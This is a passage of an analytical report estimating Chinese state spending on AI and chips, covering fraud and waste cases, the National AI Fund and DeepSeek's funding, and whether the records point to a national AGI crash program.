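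Errors in unit costs can be as serious as errors in the count. In 1976 the CIA sharply raised its estimate of Soviet military spending, mostly because it had better information about Soviet prices, so its view of Soviet forces barely changed. Similarly, if analysts discovered that a Chinese laboratory had paid three times the expected price for its chips, they would have to raise their estimate of its spending but not of its computing power. The higher spending would suggest a stronger priority, because the state had been willing to pay more for the same chips.

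Estimates of China's military spending vary widely. AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026) gives the official figure as 1.91 trillion yuan, or $276.8 billion. According to CSIS ChinaPower, leading unofficial estimates are 30 to 40 percent above the official level. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) adds items such as the paramilitary police, and its 2024 estimate of $314 billion falls within that range, compared with an official budget of $234.5 billion that year.

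The Pentagon thinks China's actual defense spending could be 40 to 90 percent above the official figure, according to *China declared a defense budget of $277 billion for 2026*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. On the 2026 budget, that would mean between 0.8 and 1.7 trillion yuan of extra spending. This could pay for about two to four gigawatts of data centres at the highest cost per gigawatt, though none of it might be spent on them.

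Secret research is only part of the extra money. FDD (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, says that undeclared spending on research and classified programs has historically raised total defence spending nearly a third above the reported figure. If so, that spending would account for almost the whole gap in the more moderate estimates, leaving very little for the paramilitary police and other known omissions. FDD's figure therefore probably includes other kinds of spending, or assumes a larger gap. An analyst should not treat a full third of the defence budget as money available for secret technology.

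Official reports of actual military spending offer little help. The finance ministry reported that defence spending in 2025 was exactly 100 percent of the budgeted amount, while central spending on stockpiles of grain and other goods was 78 percent. The armed forces may have spent what they planned, but the match could also mean that the ministry records how much it gave the military rather than how the military used it.

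### Converting yuan into dollars

Some estimates of China's military spending are much higher than the official figure, partly because they add estimates of missing items and partly because they value Chinese spending at American prices. Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham put the total at about $471 billion, roughly twice the official figure. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute put it at $711 billion for 2022.

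The second adjustment is for purchasing power. If a Chinese engineer earns 350,000 yuan and an equally good American engineer earns $100,000, then 3.5 yuan buys as much engineering as one dollar. Converting the Chinese salary at the market rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar would give only $51,000 and understate what the money bought.

This adjustment accounts for price differences, not hidden spending. Suppose the official 2024 budget of $234.5 billion omits spending equal to 35 percent of that figure. Adding the missing $82 billion brings the total to about $317 billion at market exchange rates. Multiplying by about 1.5 to adjust for prices then gives $471 billion. The extra $154 billion represents no additional yuan, so only the $82 billion could pay for something secret.

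The same check makes Eaglen's estimate of $711 billion hard to accept. The official budget for 2022 was about $229 billion. Adding 35 percent for spending missing from the budget gives $309 billion, and converting every yuan at 3.5 to the dollar instead of 6.9 raises that to about $609 billion. Reaching $711 billion would take either more missing spending or a larger price adjustment, and the adjustment is already generous because some military equipment and its parts sell at world prices. Fravel and colleagues argue that estimates of around $700 billion are mistaken, and this arithmetic supports them.

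AI spending needs different rates for different purchases. Take an assumed Chinese project that costs 100 billion yuan:

| Purchase | Billion yuan | Yuan per dollar | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers at world prices | 60 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 25 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Researchers and engineers | 15 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **18.0** |

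Using the market rate for everything would give $14.5 billion, and using the 3.5 rate would give $28.6 billion. The second figure is far too high because most of the money goes on chips, which are no cheaper in China. If export controls doubled the price of chips there, 60 billion yuan would buy only what $4.3 billion buys in the United States. The total would then fall to about $13.6 billion, so even the market rate would overstate the project.

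## Why state money often fails to become AI capability

Price differences are only one reason why the same budget can buy one government far more AI capability than another. Someone may steal the money, invest it in the wrong company, or buy chips that nobody uses, and these losses multiply. In this example with assumed figures, two cities each spend 1 billion yuan on AI computing:

| | City A | City B |
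|---|---|---|
| Share of the money that reaches the project | 95% | 70% |
| Share of that money spent on AI chips | 60% | 20% |
| Share of the time that the chips are working | 80% | 25% |
| **Value of chips at work** | **456 million yuan** | **35 million yuan** |

City A gets 13 times as much from its budget, although no single row differs by much more than a factor of three.

### A chip factory that made no chips

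Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) is the best-documented fraud in China's chip drive. Gan's *Out of bargaining chips* recounts an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Bao Enbao, who had only a primary-school education, founded the company in 2017 with a district government in Wuhan. He used the family driver's name and claimed to be a vice president of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. Bao's side promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90 percent of HSMC but never paid. The district paid 200 million yuan for the other 10 percent and added about 8 billion in 2019.

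HSMC hired a respected former TSMC executive, Chiang Shang-Yi, and bought a lithography machine from ASML. In January 2020 it mortgaged the machine for 580 million yuan without telling Chiang. In July, when local officials announced that the project had run out of money, HSMC had little more than 10 million yuan left. It closed in June 2021 without selling a chip, as Lim reports.

The amount that went missing is uncertain. 36Kr found that HSMC had received 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019 and should still have had 12.4 billion. But the sums Gan itemises come to less than 10 billion, so the 15.3 billion figure may include investors Gan doesn't name, or may not measure cash received. HSMC advertised itself as a $20 billion project, about 16 times what the district paid in.

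The HSMC case shows that staff and equipment, like budgets, can mislead. The company had a famous engineer and a coveted machine, which would have looked to an analyst like signs of a serious chip program. In the same city and years, state investors were also funding YMTC, which became China's largest maker of memory chips.

### Graft at the Big Fund

Graft can cost a fund far more than the bribe. If a manager takes a bribe of 10 million yuan to invest 1 billion in a weak company, the fund may lose most of the billion.

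In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing. On the same day, news broke of an inquiry into Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund. Taipei Times (2022) noted that Beijing had not linked the two cases. Within about a month, at least five people tied to the fund were under investigation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Three more China chip fund executives caught in corruption probe*.

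The outcome is clearest for Lu Jun, who until late 2020 ran the firm that manages the fund's money. Cao, a reporter in Shanghai, wrote that the Communist Party expelled Lu after a six-month inquiry for offences including bribery and embezzlement. Prosecutors charged Lu with bribery in March 2024. No sentence for Lu or Ding seems to be public, nor does any estimate of the fund's losses.

The fund's early results were modest even where there was no theft. The South China Morning Post reports that local companies' share of China's chip market rose only from 15.1 to 15.7 percent in the five years to 2019. Market share is a harsh measure over that period, since new factories take years to reach full production and a steady share of a growing market still means more chips. Beijing evidently thought the effort was worth continuing, because it raised the fund's third and largest phase less than two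 years after the inquiries began. The scandals are therefore poor evidence that chips had become less of a priority.

### Tsinghua Unigroup's debts

Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group majority-owned by Tsinghua University, grew mainly by borrowing to buy other companies. Its assets rose from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, according to Caixin Global's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). Its purchases included the phone-chip designer Spreadtrum and H3C, which sells digital equipment. The group owed more than 200 billion yuan by the time it defaulted in 2020, and it entered bankruptcy proceedings the next year.

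In May 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence. Cui (2025), in *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement*, reports that Zhao had helped an associate's company buy property too cheaply. The court put the embezzled assets at over 470 million yuan, less than a quarter of 1 percent of the group's debts, so Unigroup would have been in deep trouble even without the theft.

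Much of Unigroup's spending bought existing companies. A takeover can give China control of useful technology, but it doesn't create new factories or engineers, and a bankruptcy doesn't necessarily destroy existing ones. Bamboo Works' *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence* reports that a government-led consortium took over the group in 2022. YMTC, a memory maker that Unigroup had helped to found, survived its parent's collapse. An analyst who counted both Unigroup's original borrowing and the price of the rescue as chip investment would count much of the same business twice.

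### Idle data centres

Duplication wastes money without anyone breaking the law. Wang writes in an August 2026 article that investors proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Wang also repeats two figures that Reuters reported a year earlier: utilisation of only 20 to 30 percent and more than 100 cancelled projects.

Sixth Tone dates the 500 announcements to a few months between late 2023 and early 2024. TechSpot, drawing on MIT Technology Review (2025), spreads them across 2023 and 2024 and adds that builders had completed at least 150 by the end of 2024. Both can be right only if almost nobody announced a project in the rest of those two years, so 500 is best treated as a rough figure.

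The Reuters report carried by Malay Mail supports the cancellations better than the utilisation rate, because the cancellations come from procurement documents and the rate is an estimate from four people. These counts probably don't all cover the same projects, since procurement documents mostly record public ones. If they did, about 250 of the 500 projects would be unfinished or would never have got past an announcement.

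No national utilisation figure for 2026 seems to be public. The rise in server prices during DeepSeek's fundraising suggests that the newest chips have become scarce, but centres that hold older chips may still be underused. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) had already attributed the glut partly to mismatched chips. It also cited a finding that companies used less than 5 percent of the processor capacity in their own servers, but that figure covers ordinary processors, not AI chips.

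Low use can ruin a computing centre's finances. If Xuchang's centre ran at 25 percent of capacity instead of the 70 to 90 percent in its plan, its cloud income over 14 years would fall to about 665 million yuan. That would barely cover the cost of building the centre, with little left for power, staff or interest.

*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes Beijing's plan to avoid scattering computing power. The program, called Eastern Data, Western Computing, had eight regional hubs and ten large clusters, and was meant to send work to western provinces with cheaper power. Many of the 500 projects were elsewhere. The central government could name preferred locations, but it didn't stop other cities from building.

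### When the missing machine is not for sale

Honest, well-run projects can also fail for lack of one essential input. China made lithography a priority in a science plan that began in 2006. Yet CSIS reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's leading supplier, has only 4 percent of the world market for i-line machines, an older type used for simple chips. SMIC made its advanced phone chips with newer machines that China had bought from ASML before export controls blocked further sales.

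A factory with plenty of money but no suitable lithography machine can't make advanced chips. More funding may eventually produce the machine, and the secret laboratory in Shenzhen is trying to build one. But for years spending can have little effect on output, so low output in such a field is weak evidence of low effort.

### What the econometric studies found

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, estimates how industrial policy affects the whole Chinese economy. It uses listed companies' accounts and the land registry to add up cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors. This support cost about 4 percent of GDP a year, or more than 5 trillion yuan at the economy's recent size.

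Garcia-Macia and colleagues used an economic model to estimate how China's state support for firms, together with trade and regulatory barriers, shifts workers and capital between firms. For example, a subsidised factory might hire a worker who adds 100,000 yuan of output a year but would have added 150,000 elsewhere. The factory grows, but the economy loses 50,000 yuan of output a year. Across a broad sample of firms, they estimated that this misallocation lowers China's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2 percent. That is roughly 30 yuan of lost output for every 100 yuan of support, although the barriers cause some of the loss.

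The result is good evidence that Chinese industrial policy is costly, but weaker evidence about AI. The four kinds of support exclude share purchases by state funds, which are central to AI financing. The 1.2 percent figure concerns how efficiently the whole economy uses its resources, and a policy could reduce that efficiency while helping one important industry catch up.

Evidence on policy copying bears more directly on the problem of duplicate AI funds. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to sort about three million government documents and linked the policies to data on firms. Firms had lower revenue, profits and productivity where cities copied others' policies, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*. Differences between cities may explain some of that gap, because officials in places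 with weak industries and few specialists may be more likely to copy. But the result fits the finding that cities do better when they support industries they already know.

Neither study separates out AI developers or chipmakers. The closest evidence for AI is still Beraja and colleagues' count of software products, which is a poor guide to whether a company could train a frontier model.

### How waste can build an industry

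Wang argues that the Chinese system is poor at earning returns but very good at turning a technology into an industry. Electric cars are the best example. About 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019 with help from subsidies, tax breaks and easily obtained production licences. Roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020 and competition grew. The survivors had cut their costs so far that they could compete almost anywhere, and in 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars against Tesla's 1.64 million.

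Many of the losses were useful to somebody. When a carmaker failed, its engineers could join a rival and its battery supplier still had other customers. The state didn't have to guess which company would win. Solar panel makers went through similar price wars, and China now makes most of the world's supply. Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, finds that Chinese policy is making the country's trade dominance grow faster, which suggests the money wasn't simply wasted.

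The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects that failures in Chinese aircraft and semiconductors have greatly outnumbered successes, and it doubts that even electric cars justify their cost. This objection is strong if the aim is to make the country richer, but weaker if the aim is to have a domestic industry at all, because one or two surviving companies may be enough.

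For example, Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026) reports that CXMT, a Chinese memory chip maker, planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market. Few investors would have expected such a large share sale from the industry that produced HSMC, though it doesn't prove that CXMT's products match foreign ones.

Wang sees the same pattern in AI. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called the competition among them "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". But the competition helped cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90 percent. In February 2026 Chinese models for the first time handled more text than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models. A month later,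 they made up about 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

These figures are good evidence that Chinese models are cheap and widely used, but weaker evidence that state money made them so. DeepSeek was famous long before the National AI Fund bought its shares, and Alibaba and ByteDance pay for most of their own work. Developers may also choose a model for its price even when a better one exists.

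### Whether the pattern carries over to frontier training

Frontier training works better when one developer controls many chips, unlike carmaking, where a hundred companies can each run a factory and learn from the cars they sell. If 130 developers share 260,000 chips equally, each has 2,000, but a laboratory that gets half of the chips has 130,000 and can attempt a training run that none of the others could.

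Scattered chips are hard to combine because they must keep exchanging results during training. If a model with 1 trillion parameters is trained at two distant sites, and each parameter's adjustment takes 2 bytes, the sites must exchange about 2 terabytes after every step. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, this takes 160 seconds. If the calculation itself takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94 percent of the time.

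If the sites exchanged results only once every hundred steps, the chips would be busy 86 percent of the time, but the model might learn less from each step. Distance is a serious obstacle, though better methods could make scattered sites more useful. Mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips, which use different software, adds to the difficulty, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*.

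Competition could still eventually lead to concentration. Private investors and state companies have put more than 150 billion yuan into DeepSeek in two rounds, while weaker developers have given up training their own large models. The survivors can also use methods that rivals published and hire the engineers who lost their jobs. The electric-car comparison is fairly accurate in that respect.

The electric-car comparison holds up less well on timing. About ten years passed between the first rush of electric-car companies and BYD overtaking Tesla, and a government that expected AGI within a few years could not comfortably wait that long for the strongest companies to emerge. Memory-chip manufacturing is a better comparison for a frontier laboratory because each factory needs a huge investment in one place, and China's success there came through a few companies. That success suggests that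 the state can support concentrated projects when it wants to, even though its usual methods tend to spread money widely.

### What waste implies about central control

Spending measures a state's effort rather than the capability that results. Wuhan's district officials spent billions of yuan on HSMC, so they clearly wanted a chip industry, but nobody should have counted a working factory when estimating China's strength. The opposite mistake is to treat a good model as proof of a large state effort, when a private company may have paid for it.

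Waste is also some evidence about how tightly the state manages its money. Officials running a central crash program with a deadline should be less willing to fund half-empty local data centres. But the two could coexist, as the secret lithography project and the data-centre boom did. Suppose the chance of seeing a wasteful boom is 90 percent without a crash program and 70 percent with one. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.78, which lowers an initial 10 percent estimate that a crash program exists to about 8 percent.

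Idle advanced chips would be stronger evidence against a central program if leading laboratories were short of them at the same time, because a program director with real authority would move the chips to those laboratories. If the chance of seeing idle chips and a shortage together were 20 percent with a program and 70 percent without one, the same starting estimate would fall to about 3 percent. The records from 2025 come close to this pattern. TechSpot reports that struggling projects were selling surplus chips and finding few buyers, so no central program seems to have been buying everything available. It is less clear how many of those chips were good enough for frontier training.

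Some duplication would fit a crash program. The Manhattan Project paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once because its leaders didn't know which would work and didn't want to lose time finding out. But a single organisation chose those methods, compared their results and could shift resources between them, whereas Chinese cities built competing data centres to attract tenants to their own districts.

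## Whether the combined pattern fits one national AGI effort

Analysts looking at much the same Chinese evidence disagree about whether the state is running a national AGI effort. They also disagree about what such an effort would look like, and so about which spending is evidence for or against one.

### What the main analysts conclude

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson (2025) makes the boldest claim, that AGI is a top-priority project within the Communist Party's technology planning. The evidence is mostly official texts and institutions, such as China's 2017 AI plan, two Politburo study sessions on AI, and BIGAI, a Beijing institute backed by the city and two ministries. The city's 2023 measures called for pooling computing power from several clouds and exploring new paths to AGI.

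Johnson gives almost no sums. The closest example is a 2023 competition in Anhui province, which drew more than 300 teams and offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up locally. Chinese local governments attach that condition to support for all kinds of industry. Many of the policies also use the ambiguous term 通用人工智能, and some local policies may copy national ones. But the term's ambiguity can't explain state support for BIGAI, whose task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. The Chinese state does fund some AGI research, but how much that funding matters is disputed.

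Hannas, Chang and Chou, in CSET's report on Wuhan, also see a real AGI effort, one that relies partly on methods other than large language models. The city's AI computing centre grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in 2024. A group led by Peking University is building a simulator of social life, in which AI agents could learn by interacting. The report describes two large state-funded groups working towards AGI by different methods in the same development zone. Either a crash program or an ordinary research system might deliberately fund competing methods.

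Financial records are a poor test of this account. One of the Wuhan institutes planned a team of 200 researchers. At an assumed 1 million yuan each, they would cost 200 million yuan a year, about 0.05 percent of central science spending in 2025 and too little to show up in the budget. The computing centre is also modest, with about half a percent of the capacity Beijing reported in 2026, if both cities count petaflops the same way. CSET has a good case that Wuhan hosts AGI research, but a weaker one that this research gets priority for national resources.

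In its staged debate, ChinaTalk relied more heavily on evidence about funding and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, largely because state funds were dispersed and nobody was pooling chips. It also objected to treating China as a single actor, since some founders dream of AGI while officials want practical results.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China in 2025. They argued that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that China's leaders had not made it a national target. Their main point about money was that there was no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. The secret lithography project in Shenzhen weakens that argument, but not their claim about advisers' beliefs.

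Chan's article for Brookings describes Chinese companies as racing for efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in robots and other machines. Chan attributes this partly to limited money and chips and partly to government policy. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes Beijing as focused on adoption and control, with a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. Adoption goals are good evidence of what officials want in the near term. The efficiency work is harder to interpret, because a laboratory short of chips would try to use them efficiently whether it wanted AGI or a cheap chatbot.

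Much of the disagreement is about adoption spending. Chan treats adoption as a different race from the one to AGI, whereas Johnson thinks each supports the other, because useful products bring in money and political support while frontier research makes China less dependent on others. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain*, also argues that China can do both. If so, paying for AI in hospitals is compatible with an AGI effort, but it isn't evidence of one, since a government that only wanted better hospitals would spend the same money. Analysts can set most of this spending aside and concentrate on who pays for training frontier models.

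The word "race" also causes some of the confusion. Johnson says Beijing's pursuit of AGI is not a "quixotic moonshot", and ChinaTalk found no moonshot either. Both could be right if the Chinese state has AGI as a long-term goal but no crash program to build it.

### Which arguments 2026 has weakened

ChinaTalk warned that its debate was a snapshot, and one of the Skeptic's main arguments is now out of date. In early 2025 the Skeptic could say that Chinese laboratories lacked large investors and that no major start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, though DeepSeek was a special case because it had no outside investors. By October 2026 Moonshot was worth $35 billion, according to 财新网. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts DeepSeek's value at about $91.7 billion.

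The Skeptic had also argued that big Chinese technology companies were not supporting independent laboratories the way Microsoft had supported OpenAI with $14 billion. DeepSeek's second round alone raised nearly $16 billion, and Tencent was one of its two largest investors. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had once complained that investors wanted quick profits, but in 2026 they were eager to buy shares without voting rights.

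These investors may still want products. 财新网 reports in *DeepSeek计划所有部门的规模扩大1倍 融资后大举招聘* (2026) that DeepSeek planned to double the size of every department after its first funding round, and interprets the hiring as a sign that the company was starting to think about products.

Private AI investment is still about 23 times as high in the United States as in mainland China, according to an estimate by Fitch's research arm, BMI, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026). Not all the Chinese money has gone to a few laboratories. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) counts 381 unicorns, which are private companies worth at least $1 billion.

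Events have also weakened the Skeptic's claim that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, since Sugon announced one in July 2026. The argument that the state has not pooled resources has held up best. The jump in the state's share of DeepSeek's funding is better evidence about the state than private investors' new enthusiasm is, although the jump happened during a boom.

### The channels side by side

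The following table brings together the channels from the earlier sections.

| Channel | Sector focus | Recipient concentration | Stated purpose | Central control | Quality of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science budget and grants | All sciences | Very low in open AI competitions; unknown for state laboratories | Research and key technologies | Strong over totals, weaker over projects | Good totals, few recipients named |
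| Big Fund | Chips | Moderate; some large manufacturers and many suppliers | Domestic chip production | Strong | Fair; many stakes public |
| National AI Fund | AI | Unknown; about 16 known deals | Early-stage firms across the AI supply chain | Strong | Poor; no official list |
| Local guidance funds | Many industries | Very low | Local growth | Weak but increasing | Good to 2023, patchy since |
| Special bonds, LGFVs and compute subsidies | Infrastructure | Low, with a few large sites | Public services and local firms | Weak for most existing sites | Good for single projects, no AI total |
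| State bank lending | Technology and equipment | Low, with some large chip projects | Upgrading industry and supporting growth | Moderate; officials list projects, banks choose | Good totals, very broad categories |
| Procurement | Software, servers, military tools | Very low in public military contracts | Immediate use | Weak | Detailed, but secret purchases missing |
| Company capital spending | Cloud and AI | High; a few companies | Commercial services and better models | Weak, except over chip choice | Good for listed firms, poor for ByteDance |

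If a crash program were openly using one of these channels, that channel's row should show a focus on AI, a few recipients, strong central control and a purpose connected with frontier training. No row shows all four. The Big Fund comes closest in structure, but it funds chips. Company spending is concentrated, but the companies decide how to spend the money.

The eight rows are not all independent evidence, because the same local officials are behind many guidance funds and data centres. Finding money scattered in both therefore adds less than it seems to. The data are also best for ordinary purchases and small grants, where few would expect to find a national AGI program. The two easier places to hide one are the accounts of the state laboratories and the unspent money in the National AI Fund.

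### How concentrated the National AI Fund could be

Outsiders can only set bounds on how concentrated the fund's investments are, because several prices are secret and most of the money has no known destination. The 5.4 billion yuan that 战投观察 counted, plus the fund's second purchase of DeepSeek shares, comes to about 6.4 billion. DeepSeek received 1.98 billion of that and Kling 1.4 billion, leaving about 3 billion for Moonshot and the other companies.

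| Assumption | Largest recipient's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| **Money visible so far** | | |
| The 3.02 billion is split equally among 14 companies | DeepSeek, 31% | 0.16 |
| All 3.02 billion went to Moonshot | Moonshot, 47% | 0.37 |
| **Whole fund once invested** | | |
| The rest goes to a very large number of companies | DeepSeek, 3% | about 0.002 |
| The rest goes to DeepSeek | DeepSeek, 93% | 0.86 |

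The money in the first row is as concentrated as if about six recipients shared it equally, and in the second row, about three. Both figures assume that the 5.4 billion yuan includes the Moonshot investment. The amount of that investment is unknown and could change the result considerably. If the 5.4 billion yuan excludes it, and the fund supplied half of Moonshot's round, or about 12 billion yuan, Moonshot would have 65 percent of the money invested so far.

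The bounds on concentration for the whole fund are almost useless, because about 54 billion yuan is either uninvested or undisclosed. The money could be spread almost evenly across many recipients or go mostly to one.

Company registers make it less likely that the fund has already hidden a huge investment among its known holdings. For example, if it had paid 10 billion yuan for its 3.81 percent stake in the robot maker Deep Robotics, the company would have been worth about 260 billion yuan, more than twice as much as Kling. The main uncertainty is therefore what the fund will do with the rest of its money.

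A small percentage stake could still take up much of the fund's capital, so tracking stakes alone would not be enough. The fund would need to invest another 28 billion yuan in DeepSeek to put half its capital there, and at the second round's valuation it would still own less than 5 percent of the company. That investment would be among the strongest financial evidence yet of a state bet on one laboratory.

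### A national effort in chips and scattered support for models

The table suggests that Beijing runs a concentrated national effort in chips but scatters its support for AI models. The subtitle of Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, uses a similar pairing, "infrastructural statecraft, managed pluralism".

The evidence on chips is fairly strong. The Big Fund's third phase kept 284 billion yuan for chips, nearly five times as much as it gave the AI fund. The state has also restricted foreign chips and backed the secret lithography project in Shenzhen.

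China has concentrated its chip effort on replacing foreign chips and overcoming a few obstacles such as lithography, but the money supports many manufacturers, designers and toolmakers. The effort resembles a large industrial policy that includes at least one crash program.

Support for models was scattered until 2026, but DeepSeek's second round fits the mixed reading less well. State-linked investors put about 28.5 billion yuan into that one company, more than five times the National AI Fund's total known investments shortly before the round.

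The chip and model efforts may also be drawing closer. The Information reported that the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT joined the round, at between 1 and 3 billion yuan each. If the reported 27 percent state share leaves them out, counting both as state-backed would raise it to between 29 and 33 percent. The chipmakers have a commercial reason to own part of DeepSeek, which could become a major customer. They could also help the state direct scarce chips to DeepSeek, but there is no public sign that they have.

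The investor list doesn't look much like that of a single state project. According to Yicai Global, no investor supplied more than a tenth of the second round, and the largest state-linked investors each supplied less than 8 percent. The mixed reading therefore still fits the records better than one national AGI effort, though state support for the leading laboratory is becoming harder to describe as scattered.

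### An effort that needs little state money

Beijing could also pursue AGI through private laboratories and spend very little itself. Johnson describes a system in which the state builds computing centres, sets standards, and expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs at scale. In that system, small state budgets would not be evidence that AGI is a low priority.

Private money could now pay for a large part of a national AGI effort. DeepSeek's two rounds raised about 127 billion yuan from outside the state, which would cover roughly a third to a half of a one-gigawatt data centre at American prices. The government could help with permits, electricity and early access to Chinese chips, none of which would have to appear as AI spending.

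A single national AGI effort would leave financial records very similar to today's, so those records can't rule it out. The companies' behaviour is a better test. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition among Chinese AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with a shared program. Some rivals do own parts of each other's businesses. *快手可灵AI估值150亿美元融资 腾讯、阿里云、百度参投* (财新网, 2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu all invested in Kuaishou's Kling. But Kling was preparing for a possible stock-market listing, so they had an ordinary financial reason to invest. Sharing chips, researchers or unreleased models would be much better evidence of a joint effort.

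This reading could easily become impossible to disprove, since either a large or a small state budget would seem to support a national program. It needs some sign of central direction, such as a laboratory changing its research on government orders and at its own expense. DeepSeek's record so far is evidence against central direction, since Jiang's account of Liang's control fits a founder's project that the state has chosen to support.

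### Financial changes that would shift the assessment

Some changes in the records would suggest a crash program, while others would suggest industrial policy, chip self-sufficiency or a commercial boom instead.

| Change | Explanation it favours | What could reverse that judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory receives most of a national fund's money, after the fund has invested at least half its capital | Crash program | Private investors are paying the same price and buying as eagerly |
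| The state gives multi-year grants for training compute, with no repayment or sales targets | Crash program | Dozens of universities share the grants |
| State banks move loans from many local data centres to one site | Crash program | Many unrelated customers rent the site |
| Beijing closes local AI funds and gives their money to a central body | Crash program | The central body spreads the money across industries |
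| New AI money goes mainly to factories, hospitals and poorer provinces | Industrial policy | A separate program pays for frontier training |
| A new chip fund follows tighter export controls | Chip self-sufficiency | The state reserves most of the new AI chips for one laboratory |
| State investors sell DeepSeek shares soon after it lists | Commercial boom | The state replaces the shares with grants or contractual control |

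Grants for training a model would be especially strong evidence of a national AGI effort. Suppose one laboratory received 40 billion yuan a year for three years and did not have to repay it if the model failed. The annual payment would be about 9 percent of the central science budget for 2026. Officials would have to take it from other research or find new money, and a commercial investor would have no reason to offer the same terms.

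When loans fund data centres, who uses the chips matters more than where they are. If the draft 2-trillion-yuan data-centre plan went ahead and put a quarter of its money into one site, the 500 billion yuan could build about 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts at American prices. Even a site that large would fit the plan's reported aim of spreading AI through the economy if it rented computing power to thousands of companies. A long contract giving one laboratory most of the chips would make a crash program much more likely.

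Fund closures are the easiest of these changes to misread, because Beijing's campaign against duplicate funds makes more closures likely with or without an AGI program. Analysts would need to trace where the money went after a fund closed. If it went back into a city's general budget, the closure would be almost no evidence about AGI. But if several provinces had to send it to a new central body that was buying computing power for one laboratory, that would be very hard to explain as routine consolidation.
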